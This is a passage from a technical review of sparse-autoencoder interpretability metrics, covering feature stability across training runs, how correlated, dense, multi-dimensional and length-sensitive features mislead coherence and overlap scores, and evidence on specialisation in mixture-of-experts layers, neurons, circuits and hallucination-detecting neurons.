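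$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}'_j$ are directions from the two runs, and π is a one-to-one pairing. Two dictionaries with the same features score 1, regardless of the order of the features.

On Pythia-160M, top-k SAEs with 16,384 features scored about 0.80, far more than the little over 0.1 that two random dictionaries of this size would score. But the researchers had chosen each design's settings to give the highest agreement, and most other designs scored lower. The average also covers large differences between common and rare features. Matched features that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times.

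Matched features with similar directions tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of their written explanations at 8.3 out of 10 on average when their cosine similarity was above 0.58, and at 1.7 when it was below 0.11. Stability therefore helps to show which interpretations would survive retraining, which overlap and coherence within one dictionary cannot show.

Low agreement between runs can be a sign of redundancy. Song and colleagues made artificial data with 80 underlying features and trained SAEs with 160. The best match for each underlying feature had an average cosine of 0.95, yet agreement between two runs was only 0.77. They attribute the gap to spare capacity, because several learned features can represent one underlying feature equally well, and which ones are learned varies between runs. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since the comparison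 with the underlying features uses only the 80 best-matching learned features and the comparison between runs uses all 160.

High agreement between runs doesn't rule out redundancy. If every run learned each underlying feature exactly twice, the agreement score would be 1 even though half of each dictionary was unnecessary. The nine colour-and-shape features could also be perfectly stable, since every run is under the same pressure for sparsity. Features that fire often agree best across runs. They also tend to be the dominant features, among which Zhang and Wang found the most redundant links.

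Stability could still help settle what a shard represents. If SAEs trained with different seeds all separate articles from possessives, the split probably reflects a real difference in the model's activations. If each run divides determiners differently, the boundary is more likely an accident of training, and a single feature for all determiners would be easier to justify.

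## How the statistics of real activations depart from what the metrics assume

If a dictionary contains similar directions, the SAE may have learned duplicates, or the model itself may represent related concepts in similar ways. Researchers who take low similarity and low overlap as signs of good features assume that the underlying features would score low too. That would be true if the underlying features and the activations had four properties:

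- The features occur independently, so two correct features fire together only by chance.
- They are about equally rare, so one cut-off for overlap or firing rate suits them all.
- Each feature is one-dimensional, so a single direction with a varying strength captures it.
- Their directions lie evenly through the space and the activation vectors have similar lengths, so how strongly a feature fires depends on the content of the input.

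Measurements on real text and real models contradict all four.

### Correlated features in toy models

In 2022, researchers studied superposition with very small autoencoders. Each was trained to compress a list of mostly zero features into fewer dimensions than there were features, and then reconstruct the list. With four features and two dimensions, two features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions, and two that never did got opposite directions. Opposite directions work well for features that never occur together, because the active feature makes the other's value negative and a ReLU then sets it to zero. If both were active, they would cancel out.

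Two dimensions are too few to keep three correlated pairs perpendicular, so the autoencoders placed the features in each pair side by side. When the features occurred more often, the autoencoders collapsed each pair into a single direction for the sum of the two and lost the difference between them.

A larger autoencoder represented two sets of ten correlated features in only ten dimensions. The directions it learned were nearly perpendicular within each set but interfered across the two sets. The dictionary as a whole therefore had high coherence, but features that were active together barely interfered. Costa and colleagues found the same pattern with matching pursuit.

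### Interference that helps

In these toy models, interference is mostly a nuisance. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that the correlations in real text can make it useful. They used words as the features, so that the features are known but occur together as they do in real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out function words such as prepositions. Each data point covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records, with a one or a zero, whether each word appears. An autoencoder compresses this list into $m$ numbers and reconstructs word $i$ as

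$$\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\underbrace{\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2f_i}_{\text{signal}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)f_j}_{\text{interference}}+b_i\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is one if the word is present, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its direction and $b_i$ is a constant.

If words occurred independently, the interference would be noise. The autoencoder would have to keep $\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2$ close to 1 to preserve the signal and use a negative $b_i$ to filter out the noise. But if "December" often appears near "Christmas", a positive dot product between their directions lets each word serve as evidence for the other.

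In the ideal case, the features vary around their averages in only $m$ independent ways, and a linear autoencoder can reconstruct them perfectly. When $f_i$ is measured from its average, the signal contributes $\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2f_i$ to the reconstruction, so the interference must contribute the remaining $(1-\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2)f_i$.

For example, suppose that mentions of the twelve months always rose and fell in one smooth annual wave. Two dimensions would be enough to represent them, with the months at equal angles around a circle. Each direction would have a squared length of 1/6, so a month would supply one-sixth of its own reconstruction and the other eleven would supply the rest. Neighbouring months would have a cosine of 0.87. They would count as redundant under Zhang and Wang's threshold of 0.7, although each month has its own direction and the reconstruction is perfect.

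This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of the twelve directions add up to 2, compared with 12 if each direction had length one. In general, the total is about $m$ when the autoencoder exploits correlations and about the number of features when it filters out interference. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours exploiting correlations, especially when $m$ is small.

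Prieto and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 12 features whose correlations form a cycle. The autoencoder arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and in mutually perpendicular directions when it had 12. The data were the same each time, so the coherence of the correct dictionary depends on the network's number of dimensions as well as on the concepts.

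In two-dimensional maps of the Wikipedia data, which can distort distances, word directions clustered by topic when $m$ was 200. The clusters weakened when $m$ was 800 and returned with weight decay. With $m$ at 1,000, the directions for the months formed a circle in their first two principal components. No two of these directions were perpendicular, but a linear decoder recovered which months were present almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.98). "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancelled out when added together, so a passage that mentions every month would not produce a false "Christmas".

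How well the autoencoder reconstructs some words depends almost entirely on their context. It reconstructed "Beatles" very badly when that was the only word present, but with an $R^2$ above 0.5 in real passages. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles". When similar words appeared without it, the negative constant and the ReLU suppressed most of the false signal. Filtering and helpful interference can therefore work together for the same word.

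Similar directions can thus encode distinct concepts efficiently, but this mechanism does not account for most words. When $m$ was 800, a linear decoder could recover only the 522 most frequent words acceptably well, and another 4,073 needed the ReLU.

The evidence also comes from small autoencoders that use the same weights to compress and reconstruct, and the researchers chose words as the features. A language model predicts the next token instead of reconstructing a list of words, and nobody knows whether its underlying features are words. Prieto and colleagues also have no complete theory of when each mechanism dominates.

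### Evidence from language models

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, connect the month circle to larger models. They begin with word embeddings, vectors that a simple model learns only from how often words appear near one another. Such a model approximately learns the principal components of a matrix with the entries

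$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies. The entry is zero for independent words.

For months, this entry depends mainly on the number of months between them. Each row of the matrix is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the principal components of such a matrix are waves. The first two are a cosine and a sine with one cycle per year, which together draw a circle. The next have two cycles per year, then three, and so on. If the association between months fades exponentially with distance, the strength of the wave with $n$ cycles is about

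$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where σ sets how slowly it fades. The slow waves dominate, which is why the first two components show a clean circle. Karkada and colleagues found close agreement between these predictions and the geometry of months and historical years, both in word embeddings and inside large language models.

The researchers then erased every co-occurrence between two months from the word-embedding statistics. The months still formed a circle in the correct order (May was left out because it is also a verb). Other words carry the same information, because "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Number words, which are not tied to a season, could not restore the circle.

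Two concepts can therefore have similar directions even if they never occur together. Shared contexts may explain why two features have similar decoder directions but no overlap, a pattern that also suggests feature sharding. However, the erasure test involved only word embeddings. For language models, the evidence is that predicted and observed shapes match, which is weaker than showing that changing the training text changes the shape.

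These results also contradict the assumption that directions are evenly spread, as does the fact that activations cluster around a common average direction. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons for sharing dimensions. A network may use the same dimensions for marine biology and abstract algebra because the two topics almost never appear together, and an SAE should separate them. The network may also place the days of the week in a shared plane because their order matters, and pushing them apart would destroy information.

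Their method uses the matrix $F=WW^\top$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions, to look for groups of features that share a subspace. Relabelling the features leaves $F$ unchanged. In their example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. $F$ has eigenvalue 3/2 on the plane and 2 on the axis, which separates the two games. A list of the five directions would not show this grouping.

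This identifies which features share dimensions but doesn't explain why. Two unrelated features in opposite directions would give the same eigenvalue as the features for heads and tails. Distinguishing useful structure from crowding still requires evidence about what the features mean or how the model uses them.

### Features that fire on much of the text

An ideal learned feature fires rarely, but most dictionaries contain some *dense* features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. A feature that fires on 30% of tokens adds as much to L0 as 3,000 features that each fire on one token in 10,000. Researchers have therefore often suspected that dense features are caused by flawed training, and some have added penalties to remove them.

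Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this suspicion on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of one layer's dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparse features, the new SAE learned dense features as before. Dense features therefore reflect something in the activations that SAEs pick up repeatedly, although this doesn't show that each one has a meaning.

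Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions, so that each covers one half of the same line. Such a pair would count as duplicates under mutual coherence, but their co-activation overlap should be close to zero, which would normally suggest two specialised features.

The researchers identified six classes of dense feature:

| Class | What it tracks | Evidence |
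|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation above 0.4 with that distance |
| Context-binding | Which of a text's main ideas is current | Steering changes the topic of the continuation |
| Nullspace | Parts of the activation with little direct effect on the next token | Ablation changes how uncertain the model's prediction is |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first character |
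| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to other words | Part of speech predicts firing moderately well |
| Principal-component | The main direction in which activations vary | One opposite pair has a cosine above 0.75 with it |

Context-binding features are the clearest example of how a coherence score can mislead. One pair of these features in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Researchers steered the model towards each feature in such pairs, and a language model judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the judge found 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53–80% when they came from other texts. These features would get a low semantic coherence score if examples were pooled from many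 texts, although each seems to have a clear role within a text. The researchers could not rule out that the features have a general meaning that is hard to describe.

The nullspace result also rests on an intervention. Ablating one pair of features made the model's predictions less uncertain, and the effect shrank when the researchers held the model's normalisation step fixed. This suggests that the pair controls the model's confidence through normalisation. Ablating other nullspace features had almost no effect. The evidence for position, alphabet and meaningful-word features comes from correlations or the tokens they promote, so their role in the model is less certain.

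Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they studied, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Even so, a high firing rate alone does not justify discarding a feature, though it does make comparison with the rate-matched null essential.

### Concepts that need several directions

Some concepts take more than one dimension to represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that the activations of several language models contain circles for weekdays and months, and that models use these circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 also has the circles but fails at the task, so finding a circle does not prove that a model computes with it.

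*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent such a shape. A small group of features can span the whole shape, so that each point is a combination of them, or many features can tile it, each covering a small region. The table gives calculated figures for both, using twelve months spaced evenly around a perfect circle. The spanning dictionary has four features, one for each end of two perpendicular axes.

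| | Spanning features | Tiling features |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 4 | 12 |
| Features active on each month | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Cosine between neighbouring directions | 0 | 0.87 |
| Jaccard overlap between neighbours, on month tokens | 0.25 | 0 |

Both dictionaries represent every month exactly, but the metrics give conflicting results. Neighbouring tiles look redundant by cosine similarity, while neighbouring spanning features do not. The tiles nevertheless look more specialised by co-activation overlap. A label for a single spanning feature would also be vague, because each one fires on five consecutive months and only the ratio between two features' activations identifies the month.

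Which dictionary is better depends on whether the model uses the points between the named ones. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this for weekdays in *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026). They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, moved the activation along it in equal steps, and measured how the later layers and the output changed. These changed slowly near each weekday and rapidly in between, more like seven separate states than a continuous variable.

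They also looked for concepts that might occupy the gaps between days. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart on the circle. Stating a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction for early or late, outside the plane of the circle, changed it by one to two hours.

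Prompts that were uncertain about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed close to one day's direction and moved towards the centre as the prompt became less certain. This fits the idea that a feature's strength can represent confidence, and it makes seven tiling features a better description of weekdays than a few spanning ones.

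Weekdays may be an unusually favourable case for separate states, because no day lies between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for later work. They also caution that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks the regions that a model normally uses.

Continuous quantities may need spanning features. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the training data contained no correlations between cities, but the network still learned a map. A linear probe fitted to some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the map's directions lowered task accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. Similar vectors here indicate that two cities are close together, which is information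 the task requires, and neither redundancy nor co-occurrence explains the similarity.

### Features that respond to the length of the vector

Activation vectors differ in length as well as direction. A standard encoder computes the dot product

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}=\|\mathbf{w}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{x}\|\cos(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{x})$$

so doubling the length of $\mathbf{x}$ doubles the score, whatever the token means. Many language models, however, rescale each vector to a standard length before the next layer reads it. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, found that swapping the directions of two tokens' vectors in Qwen3-8B changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

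They replaced the dot product with a score that lets training choose how much length matters:

$$s_i(\mathbf{x})=e^{b}\,\|\mathbf{x}\|^{a}\cos(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{x})+b_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is measured from the decoder's constant term. Length has no effect when $a=0$, and $a=1$ gives the usual dot product up to a constant factor. BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 features were trained on one layer of Qwen3-8B, with either one value of $a$ for all features or a separate value for each.

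| Measure | Dot product | One $a$ for all | Separate $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature on eight concept tasks | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Features judged interpretable | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |
| Learned $a$ | – | 0.26 | 0.08 on average |

The new score greatly improved sparse probing without changing reconstruction or interpretability. Features in the standard and new dictionaries were matched if they fired on the same tokens and had similar decoder directions. Restricting both SAEs to the 8,661 matched features reduced the gap in probing from about 15 percentage points to 2, so most of the advantage came from features that the standard SAE had not learned.

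In the standard SAE, 86% of the unmatched features' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. Naihin and Stambler conclude that only 13.4% of its features, the matched ones, mainly encode direction. That conclusion is too strong, because the new dictionary has about 55,000 unmatched features of its own, and separate SAEs often learn different features. The concentration on long vectors is better evidence that the unmatched features respond to length, though long vectors may also belong to particular kinds of token. Equal interpretability scores are consistent with that possibility, but they could also mean that the score fails to detect features that respond to length.

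Vector length can also inflate co-activation overlap. Suppose two features each have 86% of their firings on the longest quarter of vectors and otherwise fire independently. They would fire together about three times as often as expected under the ordinary rate-matched null, even if their concepts were unrelated. Most of this excess would disappear under a null that shuffles one feature's firings only among tokens with vectors of similar length.

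A feature that responds to length may carry information that some models use. The standard SAE was 3.5 points better at detecting sentiment, and the new score lost its advantage in the deep layers of three models that use a different form of normalisation. The new score's gain on Gemma-2-2B was also much smaller, at 3.4 points. It is therefore better to test such a feature by ablating it than to discard it for its firing pattern alone.

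## Overlap as evidence of specialisation in experts, neurons and circuits

Researchers also measure overlap between parts of a language model, such as neurons, subnetworks, or *circuits*, which are sets of connected components that perform a task. Low overlap alone does not show that the parts specialise, though researchers often take it as a sign that they do. Suppose a model sent words beginning with A to M to one subnetwork and all other words to another, and both subnetworks processed their words in the same way. The subnetworks would never share an input, and removing one would harm only the words it handles, but neither would have a function of its own.

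A claim of specialisation therefore needs evidence that the parts respond to distinct inputs, that they process those inputs differently, and that removing one part harms its own function and little else. Researchers can test for distinct functions by swapping the parts; in the example, either subnetwork could perform the other's function.

### Experts that dominate different features

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts. For each token, a router selects a few experts, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of their outputs. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses on any one token.

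Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, studied three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. They trained an SAE with 1,048,576 features on each layer's output. If expert $j$ has output $\mathbf{u}_j$ and weight $g_j$, and feature $i$ has encoder direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ and constant $b_i$, then the activation of the feature when it fires is

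$$f_i=\sum_j g_j\,\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j+b_i$$

Each term in the sum is one expert's contribution. Suppose three experts raise the activation of a Java feature by 6, 3 and 1, and the other five lower it. The researchers ignore negative contributions, so the three experts get shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. They average these shares over a corpus of 1.5 billion tokens and rescale them so that each feature's shares add up to one. An expert *dominates* a feature if its final share is at least 20%, and its *dominant set* contains the features it dominates.

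The researchers computed the Jaccard overlap between the dominant sets of all 8,128 pairs of experts in each layer. The median was about 0.0001 in all three layers, and between 37.5% and 40.5% of pairs shared no features.

Small sets overlap little even when chosen at random, so these figures need a baseline. The average dominant set contains about 9,000 to 11,000 of the million features, depending on the layer. Two random sets of average size would have an overlap of about 0.005, while the observed mean is about 0.002.

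A stricter baseline keeps each feature's number of dominators, usually one or two, but chooses the experts at random. The mean overlap would then be between 0.002 and 0.003, only slightly above the observed value, so the low mean is almost entirely due to how few experts dominate each feature. The median is more informative, because two experts with typical set sizes would share 20 to 30 features under this baseline, giving an overlap more than ten times the observed median. Pairs with no shared features would also be rare.

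The overlap is concentrated in a few pairs of experts with related roles. One-tenth of the pairs account for about 80% of all shared features. A language model sorted the experts in layer 30 into 11 broad domains, and both experts belonged to the same domain in 19 of the 20 pairs with the most overlap, compared with 12.8% of all pairs.

To label the experts in that layer, Zhuo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 explain up to 2,000 features from each dominant set. They then chose four experts and asked the same model whether each explanation fitted the expert's apparent theme. For the Java expert, 86.7% of explanations fitted, compared with 1.9% of a random sample from the other experts. The corresponding figures were 78.6% and 3.5% for web development, 78.1% and 2.0% for geometry, and 59.1% and 6.7% for arithmetic and polynomials.

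These gaps are large, but the researchers took the themes from the same explanations they then tested. Other experts have less obvious roles. One covers coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness, and another covers Star Wars and competitive programming in Python. An expert can therefore have a distinctive set of features but no single function. The features don't account for everything the experts do, because the SAE left 25.1% of this layer's variance unexplained.

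Feature sharding could also make experts look more distinct than they are, because two experts that perform the same function in different contexts could then have dominant sets that don't overlap.

The study provides good evidence that experts receive distinct inputs and some evidence that they perform distinct functions, but it does not test what happens when an expert is removed. Zhuo and colleagues hypothesise that removing an expert would mainly affect the features it dominates. The equation partly guarantees this, since deleting an expert's term from the sum lowers the features it was raising. A more informative test would be to remove the Java expert and check whether the model gets worse at Java but not at geometry.

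### Neurons for different kinds of reasoning

Removal is central to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), a study of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. None is a mixture-of-experts model, so any division of labour would have to emerge during training. The 46 tasks covered four domains that different networks in the human brain are thought to support: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

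Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different correct answers, such as "The keys on the table", which requires "are", and "The key on the table", which requires "is". The researchers scored each neuron by

$$(z^{\text{original}}-z^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activation and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the model's preference for the correct answer. A neuron scores highly if it responds differently to the two prompts and the answer is sensitive to its activation. For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

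The mean Jaccard overlap was 12.9% for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for pairs in different domains. When the researchers randomly reassigned the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times, a difference this large almost never occurred (p < 0.0001).

The result depends on how many neurons count as important. The table's last column gives the overlap we would expect between random sets of the same size.

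| Share of neurons kept | Same domain | Different domains | Ratio | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

At the main threshold of 0.1%, tasks in different domains overlap about 60 times as much as chance would predict, so their neurons are far from independent. Tasks in the same domain also use largely different neurons, since an overlap of 12.9% means that two sets of equal size share about 23% of their neurons. Because overlap is low both within and between domains, the evidence for specialisation is the difference between the two figures.

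Tasks in the same domain may overlap partly because their prompts are alike. Several arithmetic tasks differ only in whether they use digits or words, and seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same template. Shuffling the domain labels cannot distinguish shared reasoning from shared wording. To address this, Han and colleagues control for similarity in meaning and test GPT-2, an older and much smaller model that cannot do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language separated from the other domains, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another.

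The researchers then took the neurons most important for one task and, while the model performed another task, replaced each neuron's activation with the value it would have on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the six models. The last two are for Qwen2.5-32B alone, on which the researchers also tried replacing each activation with its average value.

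| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Drop in same domain | Drop in other domains | Same domain, average values | Other domains, average values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The damage is mostly confined to the right domain, which is much stronger evidence of specialisation than the overlap scores alone. This pattern is clearest for language and formal reasoning. For social reasoning, the difference in the main experiment was not statistically significant.

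Replacing the neurons' values with averages causes much smaller drops because it removes their information without adding information from the wrong answer. Doing this to the physical reasoning neurons lowered the score in that domain by less than two points, so the model can mostly work without them. The neurons carry information specific to a domain, but other neurons may carry much of it too.

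### Different circuits that do the same work

If different parts of a model can do the same work, researchers may find a different set each time they look. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple copying task. The model sees a random sequence of words such as "A B C D", then some distracting words, then "A B C", and must predict "D". The researchers kept the task the same in every condition but varied how often the words occur in the training data. Four conditions each used words from a single frequency band, and a control condition mixed the bands.

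They searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The search treats the model as a network of components, with edges that carry information from one component to another, and removes each edge that has little effect on the output. Three searches per condition gave 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialised because those for the same band shared more edges than those for different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also consistently larger than those for common words.

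| Parameters | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the largest model, the overlap between bands is 0.366, but repeating the search with new words from the same band gives an overlap of only 0.385. Nearly all of the apparent difference between bands therefore comes from instability in the search, so the low overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. The right baseline here is the overlap between repeated searches, rather than chance alone.

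Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the circuits differ in function by running each one on the other bands. Accuracy fell by only one to three points on average (last two columns). They call this *phantom specialisation*, meaning that the circuits differ in structure but not in what they compute. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of a full circuit's accuracy.

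Another test added a circuit's "band-specific" edges to a core of edges found in all five conditions. The gain in accuracy on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the circuit's own band. However, these gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, and a separate analysis in the paper found that edges unique to one band add almost nothing. The test may therefore have added every edge outside the core. If so, it confirms that whole circuits transfer but provides little evidence about the edges unique to one band.

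The averages also don't show that, in the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. They also suspect that the small advantage on a circuit's own band is an artefact of how they disable edges, because it vanished when they set the disabled activations to zero. But in the three largest models, setting them to zero reduced accuracy to almost nothing, so a small real advantage remains possible.

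For the representational test, the researchers took the model's activations at the final position in one prompt and inserted them into a prompt from another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band. The swaps show that the model represents the answer in the same form across bands. They are weaker evidence that it finds the answer in the same way, because they worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer.

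A positive control makes the overall result more convincing by showing that the tests can detect specialisation. The researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying a word from the prompt or recalling an answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

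The study covers small models and narrow tasks and does not examine features within components. It doesn't contradict the findings of Han's team, whose interventions did have different effects across domains.

### Neuron selections that are not unique

Other researchers have claimed that a handful of neurons can be used to detect and influence hallucination, in which a language model gives a false or unsupported answer. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested this claim on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They generated ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups from the activity of 348,160 neurons, with an L1 penalty that removed most of the neurons.

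In Gemma, only four to nine neurons remained for each of three sets of questions, yet a classifier using them predicted hallucination well on two of the sets. It ranked a hallucinated case above a faithful one 97% of the time on biomedical questions and 81% on trivia, but only 63% on general web questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

The neurons had a much smaller effect on the model's answers. Turning off the nine trivia neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. The drop was statistically significant, but turning off neurons that cause hallucination should raise accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because the classifier can also select neurons associated with correct answers.

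The selected neurons were also not unique. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of 22 neurons selected for Gemma across the three sets of questions had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When they resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the mean Jaccard overlap between selections was between 0.45 and 0.69.

The L1 penalty helps explain this. It doesn't favour either of two neurons with the same activity in a classifier, just as it doesn't push an SAE to merge exact duplicates. If the neurons differ slightly, small changes in the data can determine which one the classifier keeps. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, favours spreading the weight over both. When the researchers switched to an L2 penalty and selected the same number of top-ranked neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons were among them.

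The neurons selected varied even more between kinds of question. The selections for biomedical and web questions shared no neurons, but a classifier trained on either set still did better than guessing on the other. As with the circuits, separate parts carried some of the same information.

### Redundancy in a multi-expert SAE

Researchers have also built SAEs out of experts, mainly to save computation. The dictionary is divided among the experts, and a router selects which ones to run on each token. The Switch SAE, an earlier design, runs only one expert per token. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, report that the Switch SAE's experts often learn the same features. Co-activation overlap cannot detect this duplication because features in different experts never fire on the same token, so even exact copies have an overlap of zero.

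Xu and colleagues changed the SAE so that it runs at least two experts on each token and keeps the strongest activations across all of them. They also split each encoder direction into its expert's average direction and a remainder, which they multiplied by $1+\omega$, where $\omega$ is learned. They found that $\omega$ always became positive and concluded that the SAE learns to amplify fine detail. But the encoder could learn the same final directions with $\omega$ fixed at zero, so a positive $\omega$ does not by itself show that the directions became more varied.

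They report 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less feature redundancy than existing multi-expert SAEs. They attribute part of the redundancy to *activation collapse*, in which diverse inputs activate the same few features. This is a similarity between inputs, which is different from a similarity between features. A simple measure of it is the average number of active features that two tokens share:

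$$S=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{s<t}|A_s\cap A_t|=\sum_i\frac{n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of features active on token $t$, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens on which feature $i$ fires. The two expressions are equal because a feature that fires on $n_i$ tokens adds one shared feature to each of the $n_i(n_i-1)/2$ pairs of those tokens. $S$ therefore depends only on how often each feature fires, not on which features fire together.

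The table compares three small dictionaries on four tokens, with two features active on each token. The last column gives each feature's highest Jaccard overlap with any other feature. This value is the same for every feature within a dictionary.

| Features active on tokens 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | Features shared by two tokens, on average | Highest overlap with another feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 / 2, 3 / 3, 4 / 4, 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
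| 1, 2 / 1, 2 / 3, 4 / 3, 4 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1, 2 / 3, 4 / 5, 6 / 7, 8 | 0 | 1 |

The first two dictionaries have the same token score, but in the second every feature always fires with a partner. The third has the best possible token score even though half its features fire redundantly. A large drop in this kind of score would show that the SAE spreads its activity over more features, but not that it has fewer duplicates.

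Neither kind of score tests whether the experts specialise. Xu and colleagues varied the number of active experts and removed the scaling step, and both changes affected reconstruction, but those experiments test the design as a whole. To test whether an individual expert has its own function, researchers would need to disable it, or send its tokens to another expert, and see which inputs the SAE then reconstructs badly.
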